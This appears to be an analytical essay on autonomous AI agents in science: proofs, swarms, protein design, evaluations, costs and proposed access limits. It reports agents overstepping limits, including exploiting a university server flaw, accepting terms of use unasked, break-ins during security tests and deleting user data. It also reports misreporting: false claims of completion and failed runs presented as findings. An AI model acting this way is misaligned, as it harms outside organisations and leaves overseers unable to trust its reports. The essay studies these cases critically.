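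OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's staff heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, and then assigned agents to all those still open. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

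Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the other groups. Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

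The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, an average of more than eight a second. Nobody could have approved each step, so a search on this scale required autonomy. OpenAI's staff still chose the problem and redirected the search several times.

A search on this scale may not have been the only way to make progress. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked together for about a year with help from Claude and Codex. By mid-August, they had proved similar breakdowns for two related sets of fluid equations, building on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had not yet solved Navier–Stokes, but their progress shows that people working closely with AI could also get far on this kind of problem.

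OpenAI executives put the cost of the company's search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though OpenAI's own costs may have been much lower.

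A much smaller search also produced an important result. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. According to the hypothesis, all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Claude proved that more than 66% of them do, up from the previous best of about 42%. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and a computer checked it in Lean.

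This is better evidence for the value of autonomy than the Navier–Stokes proof is, because the employee left every mathematical choice to Claude. A chatbot that needed the user to choose each step would have been little help to someone without the training to make those choices.

In October, OpenAI released 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 more open problems, according to Mint. Many mathematicians were unhappy. They value open problems partly because searching for a solution produces new methods, and they complain that the AI's papers contain few ideas they can use. Martínez-Zoroa called the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "a bit of a Frankenstein" of different pieces of research. Agents can therefore be better than people at finding an answer but still leave people much of the work of understanding it.

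Mathematics suits agents partly because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a computer can reject an invalid proof. The proof checker Lean checks only the statement it receives, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut hidden in a definition. The steps were valid but did not prove what the researchers had intended.

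### The swarm experiment

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work at Purdue University, tried something similar in less famous areas of research. They had spent part of 2026 building research tools that relied on a person to choose the direction, suggest papers and check each result before the work continued. None of these tools produced much useful research. The Hugging Face break-in made them wonder what autonomous agents could do if given a worthwhile problem and left to work.

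The researchers gave groups of agents, or swarms, a description of a research area, a collection of papers and access to scientific software. The areas ranged from a single topic in quantum computing to a whole field of optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution under given limits. The researchers told the agents to make correct and useful progress and not to stop, but gave them no scientific ideas. Another agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

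Most of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, using Codex and Claude Code on a single computer. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At per-token prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000.

The agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts, but nobody has carried any of them out. Most of the claimed advances are modest, such as replacing a rough mathematical bound with an exact one. A few drafts claim to disprove published conjectures.

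The quality of this work is uncertain because Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of it. They found no major scientific error in that part. Lean verified some of the proofs, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that the statements in Lean match the claims in the drafts. They estimate that checking all 53 potential papers and programmes, at three days for each one, would take one person about 160 working days.

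The agents' reviews did catch serious mistakes. In one project, agents reported verified solutions to a type of bounding problem for 269 of 289 test cases. Other agents later reviewed the results and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired the program and repeated the work, which reduced the number to 203.

Gusev and Bernal Neira think their earlier tools failed because people kept interrupting the agents. Once they stopped directing the work, they had results within a day. They see this as an example of the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat carefully designed ones.

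But their comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy. They started building the earlier tools when models were weaker, and never developed them enough to test them properly. Some of the swarm's results came from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but even that model was released after they started work on the earlier tools. A fairer test would give the earlier tools and the swarm the same model and token budget, and have experts judge the results without knowing which system produced them.

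### Laboratory ideas and protein designs

Agents have also suggested ideas that worked in the laboratory. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced the scarring. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A random split of the same five drugs into groups of two and three would put both effective ones in the group of three 30% of the time.

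In November 2026, OpenAI published a larger test, in which a general model worked with specialised ones to design proteins. The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN proposed amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

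OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidate proteins in the laboratory, and 35 of them, about 11%, attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the successes were for one target, and another target had only one success. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached.

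An 11% success rate does not show that GPT-6.2 is better than a specialised model. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model that also designs protein shapes, reported higher rates. OpenAI points out that the rate depends on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as attachment. A fair comparison would use the same filters and laboratory test for both models. A protein can also attach to its target without any useful effect.

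OpenAI compared the models more directly in computer tests. The results in this table come from Infobae, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* and HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*:

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a protein's whole shape from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38, internal model | 0.93, ESMFold2 |
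| Design a protein around a required fragment | 43.7%, internal model | 27.8%, RFdiffusion |
| Design a protein with a specified overall shape | 18.9%, internal model | 17.1%, Proteina |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93%, GPT-6.2 | 50%, DiffDock-L |

The general models did well at design but poorly at AlphaFold's original problem, predicting a protein's whole shape. They are improving at that too, since the earlier GPT-5.6 scored only 0.16. However, RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so newer specialised models might do better on the tasks those two were built for.

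A general model's main advantage is flexibility. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that researchers can change the task by changing the prompt, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training. But Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, said key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich who commented on OpenAI's results, expects specialised models to keep an advantage on most individual tasks.

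The experiment needed only limited autonomy. GPT-6.2 had to write its own code, but people chose the targets and other models handled the later stages. The process resembled a fixed pipeline with an agent in one stage.

There are good reasons to expect agents to keep using specialised software. The chemistry blogger cwagen argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that it is wasteful to use a large language model for a calculation that a small program can do faster. Specialised software can also correct an agent's reasoning. For example, an agent may be convinced that a molecule fits into a protein until a simulation shows that it is too big. cwagen works for a company that sells such software, but both points are sensible.

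An agent can also create a specialised method for others to use. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 found a way to predict the structure of capsids, protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Biologists may now be able to use the method without having an agent reinvent it.

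### Mistakes in interpreting evidence

Scientists have to change their minds when an experiment contradicts them, and agents have often failed to do this. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study in which agents worked on chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools to run experiments, some simulated and some on real laboratory equipment.

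The researchers labelled each step in 619 attempts. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the attempts and made an unsupported claim in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. N.M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, concludes that AI is best suited to well-defined tasks.

The study tested three language models in two agent designs, but none of them was a reasoning model, so it may underestimate current agents. But newer models still make similar mistakes. Mythos 5 explained away repeated signs that it was attacking real computers, and GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment in a test by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress.

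Epoch gave agents work that its own staff do, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. It graded the results against the requirements it would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only its conclusions would have been misled. A researcher running the experiment step by step with a chatbot would have been more likely to notice the empty answers.

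Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

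These scores come from a single organisation, Epoch, which did not test simpler tools on the same tasks. But they do show what kind of work an agent can take over, since agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also tested whether AI can automate AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no.

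Agents may also wrongly report that they have finished. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 test of 97 complete scientific workflows, in which the best agents finished only 20. Three-quarters of the failed Claude Code runs that the researchers examined ended with the agent reporting that the work was complete.

Such results can quickly become outdated. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks based on real research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22%. Hindustan Times reported that Mythos 5.2 had reached 74.6% by November. The benchmark includes simulations and data analysis that a computer can score, so progress on it may not carry over to the judgments that caused trouble at Epoch.

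### Agents compared with pipelines

Many of these results compare a new agent with people, older software or a different model. To measure the value of autonomy itself, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks in three ways: as an agent, in a fixed pipeline and with a single call. They would also have to record the cost of each.

Early comparisons in programming favoured simpler designs. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed sequence in which a model located a software fault, wrote possible repairs and tested them. It fixed 32% of 300 faults at about 70 cents each, a better result than open-source agents achieved at the time. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that simple methods, such as calling the model again after a failed test, could match complex agents at a much lower cost. Both studies used models that are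 now far out of date.

Two 2026 projects allow a rough comparison for scientific research because both used Claude Opus 4.8. One was ScientistTwo, a Google pipeline that tries to improve on methods in published machine-learning papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, and that the 33 cases with a cost analysis cost about $3,800 each on average. Nine human reviewers read 33 of its papers and judged them about as good as accepted papers written by people.

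In the other project, an agent spent six days on open problems, starting from the same point as two human research teams. It completed a lot of the engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

The pipeline did better, but it had easier conditions because its problems came with data and a program that could score each attempt. Most of the evidence for its success also comes from the people who built it. In the swarm experiment, by contrast, agents did better after people removed the fixed structure. A pipeline may work well when its designers already know the right steps and can measure progress, and may hinder the work otherwise.

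A cost comparison should include checking the results. If each attempt costs *c* to produce and *k* to check, and a fraction *p* of attempts are useful, each useful result costs (*c* + *k*) ÷ *p* on average.

The swarm's $15,000 of computing comes to about $280 for each of its 53 potential papers and programmes. If an expert at $60 an hour took three eight-hour days to check each one, checking it would cost $1,440, about five times as much as producing it. If half the results were useful, each useful one would cost about $3,400 in computing and checking.

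A cheaper agent would barely reduce that total, but a more reliable agent or a better automatic check could reduce it a lot. Reliability was a problem in a 2026 project that used AI to look for solutions to 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 proposed solutions that people graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, so people graded about 15 for every meaningful one.

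### How much access the research needed

The most successful research agents needed a lot of computing power but little access to private data:

| Research | What the agents could access |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | A stored copy of the internet, tools for running code and messages from other agents in the group |
| Purdue swarms | The internet, research papers and full control of one computer |
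| OpenAI's protein tests | Basic coding tools, with restrictions on internet access and specialised AI |

None of this work required an agent to read someone's email or make payments. OpenAI monitored the Navier–Stokes agents and kept them isolated. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents more access than they now recommend and acknowledge that they paid too little attention to security. They advise other researchers to run agents on a separate computer, with only the credentials the agents need.

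Access to published research did matter, because the Purdue agents found their problems and methods in the papers they could read. A stored collection of papers can meet much of this need without a live connection, although it may miss new papers and those behind a paywall.

Medical research may require private data, such as the patient records an agent might need to look for a drug's side effects. Google DeepMind points to OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers analyse health data securely, as a possible model for agents. An agent in such a system would still need access to sensitive data, but would not need an open internet connection at the same time.

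### Which tasks favour an agent

The evidence suggests that a few features of a task matter more than its scientific field:

| Feature | A simpler tool has the advantage when | An agent has the advantage when |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | People know the steps in advance | Each result changes what to try next |
| Past examples | There are many measured examples to train on | The problem is new or has few examples |
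| Repetition | The same calculation has to run thousands of times | One difficult problem justifies a long search |
| Checking | A person has to judge each result | A computer can cheaply reject wrong answers |

Agents have done so well in mathematics, and worse in Epoch's open-ended tasks, partly because answers in mathematics are easier to check. But a task with easily checked answers doesn't always need an agent. AlphaEvolve also depends on an automatic score, and it follows a search procedure that people designed in advance. Agents are most useful when a computer can check the answer but nobody knows how to reach it.

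Many projects contain both kinds of task. In the blood-pressure example, a pipeline could extract the results from most of the 200 papers and set aside those where it found no clear number. An agent could then search the supplements and charts for the missing numbers and record the page where it found each one. The researcher would have a short list to check, and could choose the statistical test before seeing the results. The agent would need access to the set-aside papers and perhaps the publishers' websites, but not to the researcher's email.

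## Why choose an agent for scientific work when a simpler tool would do?

Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, thinks science does not need autonomous AI. In an opinion article for Newsday in June 2026, he answers the common claims that it will improve health, cut the cost of research and speed up work on urgent problems. He objects to systems that design their own workflow and change course without a person, but not to all AI in science, and he calls AlphaFold a turning point.

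### Hosseini's case against autonomous AI in science

On health, Hosseini replies that research helps people only if it follows human values. People disagree about those values, and they are hard to turn into rules that an AI system will reliably obey. He imagines an autonomous gene sequencer whose results nobody can properly evaluate, attribute or trust, because nobody can see how it reached them.

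Part of this objection also applies to simpler tools. AlphaFold's internal calculations are hard to interpret, but biologists trust its predictions because they can compare them with measured protein structures. An agent makes a long series of choices about data and methods, and a researcher who cannot retrace them may have no comparable way to check the result.

Hosseini argues that the claimed cost savings often leave out the development and maintenance of the AI, its environmental effects, the people who must supervise it and verify its output, and the work redone after errors. This is probably his strongest point, since checking the Purdue swarm's papers would cost far more than producing them.

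His example on speed is climate change. He writes that scientists already have enough evidence and plans, but that environmental policy and people to protect vulnerable ecosystems are missing. In his view, autonomous AI would add its own environmental damage and produce many poor results for people to sort through. He may be right about climate policy, but his argument does not apply to problems where the knowledge itself is missing, such as finding a drug for liver fibrosis.

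Hosseini wants "AI in the loop", where people do the research and AI helps to check and strengthen it. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an AI system does the research and a "human in the loop" verifies it. He predicts, without giving figures, that AI developers and the owners of computing infrastructure will benefit most from autonomous research tools. Developers clearly gain from selling agents, but a biologist who uses one to find a useful drug gains too.

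### Google DeepMind's case for agents

Google DeepMind, which develops research agents, begins its case for them with how much a scientist now has to know. Each field's literature keeps growing, and many questions in drug discovery or climate modelling cross several fields. An agent can search far more of that literature than one person can, and may connect findings that specialists in separate fields would not read together.

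The company's main example comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. He and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one matched the team's finding that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses, which let them move into new host species.

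The match is impressive, but Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments. Someone without their results would have needed laboratory work to choose among the five plausible ideas. Co-Scientist also needed little access for this work. Its component agents proposed, criticised and ranked hypotheses, which required a lot of autonomy in searching but no power to change anything outside the system.

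Google DeepMind accepts that testing ideas has not become easier as quickly as producing them. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the gap is wider in medicine than in mathematics, because biomedical tests are slow and expensive and may answer only part of the question.

#### Agents that run scientific software

A laboratory can use an agent and specialised models together, as OpenAI did to design proteins. Google DeepMind thinks science suits agents partly because such models already exist for agents to use, in fields including protein design and weather forecasting. The agent can convert one program's output into the next one's input, and try something else if a step fails.

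R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes an agent from Sapio Sciences, a laboratory software company, that connects to Anthropic's Claude Cowork through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI assistants to other systems. After a single instruction, such an agent can fetch files from email, search the laboratory's electronic notebook and write a report. Rob Brown, who heads Sapio's scientific office, says he no longer builds database queries by hand, although he could easily do so.

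This convenience depends on broad access. An agent that can read the email and the notebook and send the report to someone outside has the full "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out.

### Why laboratories and developers may prefer an agent

A laboratory's questions change, and one agent can work on many of them, whereas a programmer has to build or adapt a pipeline for each. Early use of Claude Science, a research product Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026, provides some direct evidence of this. Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that it comes with more than 60 ready-made connections for fields such as genomics and structural biology. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, used it to search obscure databases for evidence about the genetics of a brain cancer.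 Claude Science also suggested further analyses, often including the three he had in mind and a couple he had not thought of. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle used it mainly to write literature reviews.

A pipeline built for Francis's databases would have been no use to Lecoq. But Anthropic had given both men early access, and two users cannot represent scientists in general. Lecoq also found occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully.

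Agents' flexibility also has limits. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the detailed instructions and software developers wrote for each early agent often failed to work with other agents or even with later models. A laboratory that tailors an agent to its own methods may have to repeat some of that work when it changes agents or models.

Shorter set-up time is another documented reason. Matej Balog, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that many scientists lack the skills to build the software they need. Most have little programming training, and university laboratories seldom offer competitive careers to specialist software engineers. A scientist can ask an agent in ordinary language for a program that merges three datasets and have a usable one within minutes.

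A program that an agent writes is itself a simpler tool. Once a person has tested it, the laboratory can run it on new data without the agent. Faster programming therefore strengthens the case for using an agent to build a tool and weakens the case for having it repeat the whole task every time.

Developers may prefer agents because a general product can sell to more people. A company that has already trained a general model can enter a new field by adding connections and instructions, while a specialised model needs suitable data, its own training and enough customers in one field to pay for both. Anthropic's range, which includes Claude Code for programmers, Claude for Healthcare and Claude Science, fits this pattern, but the motive is an inference.

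Some organisations openly want automated research for its own sake. A pipeline that does their current task well would not satisfy them, because they want to automate future tasks too. OpenAI has set a date for its automated AI researcher. *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?* (Buccella, 2026) reports that the US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is to train agents on federal scientific data to "automate research workflows". Parallel Bio, a biotechnology company, is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids and collect data day and night while biologists design the experiments.

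Most drug industry leaders see AI's benefits outside the laboratory for now. The Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 300 of them in spring 2026. According to R&D World, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reports, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in work at the laboratory bench.

Career pressure may also lead scientists to choose agents, but the evidence is only circumstantial. Universities and funders reward publications, so scientists have a reason to use tools that help them publish more. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes Carl, a system from Autoscience Institute that submitted four papers to an AI conference, with varying amounts of human help. Reviewers who did not know that an AI system had written the papers accepted three of them. Google DeepMind also says that scientists are using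 AI to write more and more papers and grant applications, but a chatbot can help with that too.

### A worked comparison of costs

The financial choice depends on how many times the laboratory will repeat a task. For *n* repetitions, each system's expected total cost is

*S* + *n*(*c* + *k* + *h*),

where *S* is the cost of setting it up, *c* is the computing cost of one task, *k* is the cost of checking the result, and *h* is the expected harm, meaning the chance of an incident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

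Suppose a laboratory wants to run the same kind of analysis on 100 datasets, and an hour of anyone's work costs $60. All the numbers in this example are invented. A programmer needs 100 hours to build a pipeline, while a scientist can set up an agent in five. Checking a result takes ten minutes with the pipeline, which uses the same method every time, and half an hour with the agent, which may have changed the method.

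Suppose also that, for each dataset, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident, such as damaging another organisation's system. An incident would cost the laboratory $10,000 and outsiders $30,000. The pipeline has so little access that its expected harm is close to zero.

| Cost | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $6,000 | $300 |
| Computing, per dataset | $1 | $5 |
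| Checking, per dataset | $10 | $30 |
| Expected harm to the laboratory, per dataset | $0 | $10 |
| Expected harm to outsiders, per dataset | $0 | $30 |
| Laboratory's total for 100 datasets | $7,100 | $4,800 |
| Everyone's total for 100 datasets | $7,100 | $7,800 |

The laboratory saves $2,300 by choosing the agent, but outsiders bear an expected loss of $3,000. If the laboratory had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the pipeline.

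Which tool is cheaper depends as much on the number of datasets as on whose costs are counted. For ten datasets, the agent costs $1,050 and the pipeline $6,110, even when outsiders' losses are included. For 1,000, the pipeline is far cheaper even for a laboratory that ignores those losses. From 90 to 167 datasets, the laboratory has a conflict of interest, because the agent costs it less than the pipeline would but costs the laboratory and outsiders together more.

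If an agent helped write the pipeline and cut the programmer's work from 100 hours to 20, the pipeline would cost the laboratory $2,300 for 100 datasets, less than half the cost of using the agent directly. The pipeline would then be cheaper for 27 or more datasets. This assumes that the same steps suit every dataset. Whenever they don't, somebody has to revise the pipeline, which raises its cost relative to using the agent directly.

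In practice, the laboratory would not know the chance of an incident. If it were 1 in 1,000 per dataset, the laboratory would have a 90% chance of finishing all 100 datasets without an incident (0.999¹⁰⁰), and might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the risk was negligible.

The cost of experiments can outweigh all these costs. If every result led to a $5,000 laboratory test, of the kind Zitnik has in mind, testing 100 results would cost $500,000. The laboratory should then care most about which system suggests fewer false leads. An agent that prevented one failed test would save $5,000, ten times the computing cost of all 100 runs.

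### Two ordinary research tasks that went wrong

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is more relevant to laboratories because it covers tasks in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, from the Japanese technology site ITmedia, describes two such cases that could easily arise in research.

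In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had to run a scientific analysis and tried a public tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, the model looked for another way, found a security flaw in the site's software, and used it to run the calculation on the university's server.

A scientist who got the same error would probably have tried again later, written to the tool's maintainers or used a different program. A pipeline would have recorded the failure and either stopped or moved on to the next item. The model may have run the same calculation the public tool was meant to perform, but the university had not offered visitors control of its server. The university's staff would also have to investigate the intrusion before they could know it was harmless.

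In the other case, Claude Mythos 5 needed data from a website that required visitors to accept terms of use. The model accepted the terms itself through an application on the site, then obtained the data.

Agreements of this kind often forbid users to share the data or try to identify the people in it, and many institutions let only certain staff sign them. A chatbot could at most have told the researcher that the terms existed, but an agent can accept them. If that acceptance is valid, the laboratory has taken on duties that nobody there has read; otherwise, it holds data that it has no permission to use.

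Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. They are also not a sample of normal use. According to ITmedia, the company runs a test task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to expose rare behaviour. But a widely used research agent will also perform a task thousands of times, for customers who each see only a few of the runs. Research routinely involves error messages and access forms, so an agent will have many chances to make the same mistake.

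### Patient data and laboratory equipment

A leak of medical records is harder to repair than most leaks because patients cannot change a diagnosis as they would a password. So far, the published concerns come mainly from trials and discussions, not from known leaks by research agents. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* describes a workshop where participants examined using language models to remove identifying details from clinical data before public release. The work revealed bias in the models. A biased model might miss some groups' names more often than others', leaving those patients easier to identify.

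The workshop also considered AI-drafted consent forms for clinical trials, which raised concerns about accuracy and who would be responsible for mistakes. A fixed pipeline could perform either of these tasks, so the risk would remain if a simpler tool replaced the agent. The main benefit would be preventing the system from moving the data elsewhere.

A ban on agents would not necessarily keep the data inside the laboratory either, because a scientist can still expose patient records by pasting them into a personal chatbot account. In November 2025, Sapio surveyed 150 laboratory scientists and found that 45% were using public AI tools through personal accounts, according to R&D World. Sapio sells an alternative to these tools, so it has an interest in this finding.

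When an agent controls laboratory equipment, its mistakes can have physical effects. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that develops scientific agents, gives the examples of an agent that ignores a temperature limit or a material's toxicity. The agent could cause damage before a technician noticed the danger.

GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports a proposal by the researcher Cong that an AI system carry out the experiment while scientists set its objectives and constraints, interpret the results and manage the risks. Cong fears that a system free to interpret everything would begin to invent findings. This division of work would protect equipment only if something outside the model enforced the constraints, such as a heater that cannot exceed a safe temperature whatever command it receives.

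### What scientists would hand over

For its November report, Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the United States about agents in their own research. They worked in the natural, applied and social sciences and came from a network Ai2 had built through an earlier survey. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that Ai2 calls the study exploratory, so the findings show what some scientists think but not how common each view is.

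Many of the scientists wanted to delegate slow and repetitive work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. A fixed pipeline could do some of this work, especially data processing, so wanting to delegate it does not necessarily mean wanting an autonomous agent.

The researchers wanted to verify more than the final answer. Several already checked AI-generated statements against the original publications. They worried about confident errors, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that a researcher also needs to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what files it opened. A researcher using a pipeline can learn most of this from its code, but with an agent somebody has to read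 the record of each run.

The scientists disagreed about which tasks to keep for themselves. One biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was willing to automate routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but thought it could be unfair, or a breach of confidence, to use AI to review someone else's unpublished work. A political scientist feared that limits on what models may discuss would obstruct research on political violence.

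A researcher's experience also affected the choice. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. An established scientist might lose nothing by automating a familiar procedure that a trainee ought to perform by hand. A laboratory could therefore give the same task to an agent in one project and to a student in another, even if the agent were faster in both.

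Ai2's work with medical researchers at Providence, a US health system, suggests that scientists have good reason to keep judging which hypotheses make sense. Ai2 reports that its AutoDiscovery agent produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. The agent became much more useful once the researchers supplied their knowledge of the field. At Purdue, by contrast, the agents did better without direction. The difference may be due to the subject, since a computer cannot yet identify which patterns in hospital data matter to a patient.

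### Researchers' responsibility for their agents

Ai2 holds that scientists remain responsible for work they delegate. The researcher chose to use the agent, gave it access and put their own name on the paper. The agent cannot answer a critic years later or lose a post for misconduct. On this view, a scientist whose agent entered a university's server could not excuse the intrusion by saying nobody had told the agent to do it.

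The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which an error or invented result causes harm and no person is clearly answerable. For example, if several scientists share an agent, one may have chosen its tools, another may have written the request and a third may have used the output. The essay suggests that institutions may need specialists to validate AI-assisted work. This would put a named person in charge of the checks, but it could also encourage scientists to leave all the checking to that person.

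Drug companies are settling on a narrower rule. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance told R&D World that a person must look at anything a language model drafts before it goes to a regulator. The rule makes someone responsible for reading each document, but it does not cover what an agent did while gathering the material. A reviewer could approve an accurate report without learning that the agent had accepted a data-use agreement to write it.

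Responsibility also limits how much work a scientist can sensibly delegate. If the two Purdue researchers published everything their agents produced without checking it, they would be responsible for claims they had no good reason to believe. Hosseini dislikes any arrangement that turns scientists into checkers of AI output, while Ai2 wants better records and finer control over data so that scientists can check that output well. Until such records exist, a researcher who cannot reconstruct what an agent did has a good reason to use a pipeline, even if the agent would finish the task sooner.

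## What limits have been proposed, and what do they give up?

A laboratory that finds agents too risky can go back to a pipeline, but most proposals don't go that far. The mildest restrict what an agent can access. Stricter ones reserve certain actions for people, rule out full autonomy, or replace agents with systems that only predict. Lawmakers have also made proposals, which mostly apply to developers of the largest models.

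### Limiting what an agent can access

Under least privilege, an agent working on the 200 blood-pressure papers would get only the access that job requires. It could read the papers, write to one table and visit the publishers' websites, and it would lose this access when the job ended. These limits don't depend on the model's judgment, so they hold even if an attacker has deceived the model or if it has lost or ignored an instruction.

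| Limit | Harm it could have prevented or reduced | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A login that can read and label email but not delete it | The loss of Summer Yue's emails | The owner has to do the deleting |
| A separate account for the agent | Doubt about whether a person or an agent sent a message | Someone has to maintain a second set of permissions |
| A copy of the data instead of the live system | The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database | The data may be out of date, and someone has to transfer the useful changes |
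| No internet connection | The break-ins by Claude during security tests | The agent cannot fetch new papers or use online services |

A copy protects data from loss but not from theft, since a copy of patient records is as sensitive as the original.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. People often choose an agent because they don't know in advance what steps a task will take, so they can't list the access the agent will need. They can grant very little access at first and let the agent request more, but then they have to answer its requests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers make agents more useful partly by giving them broader access and less oversight, which conflicts directly with safety.

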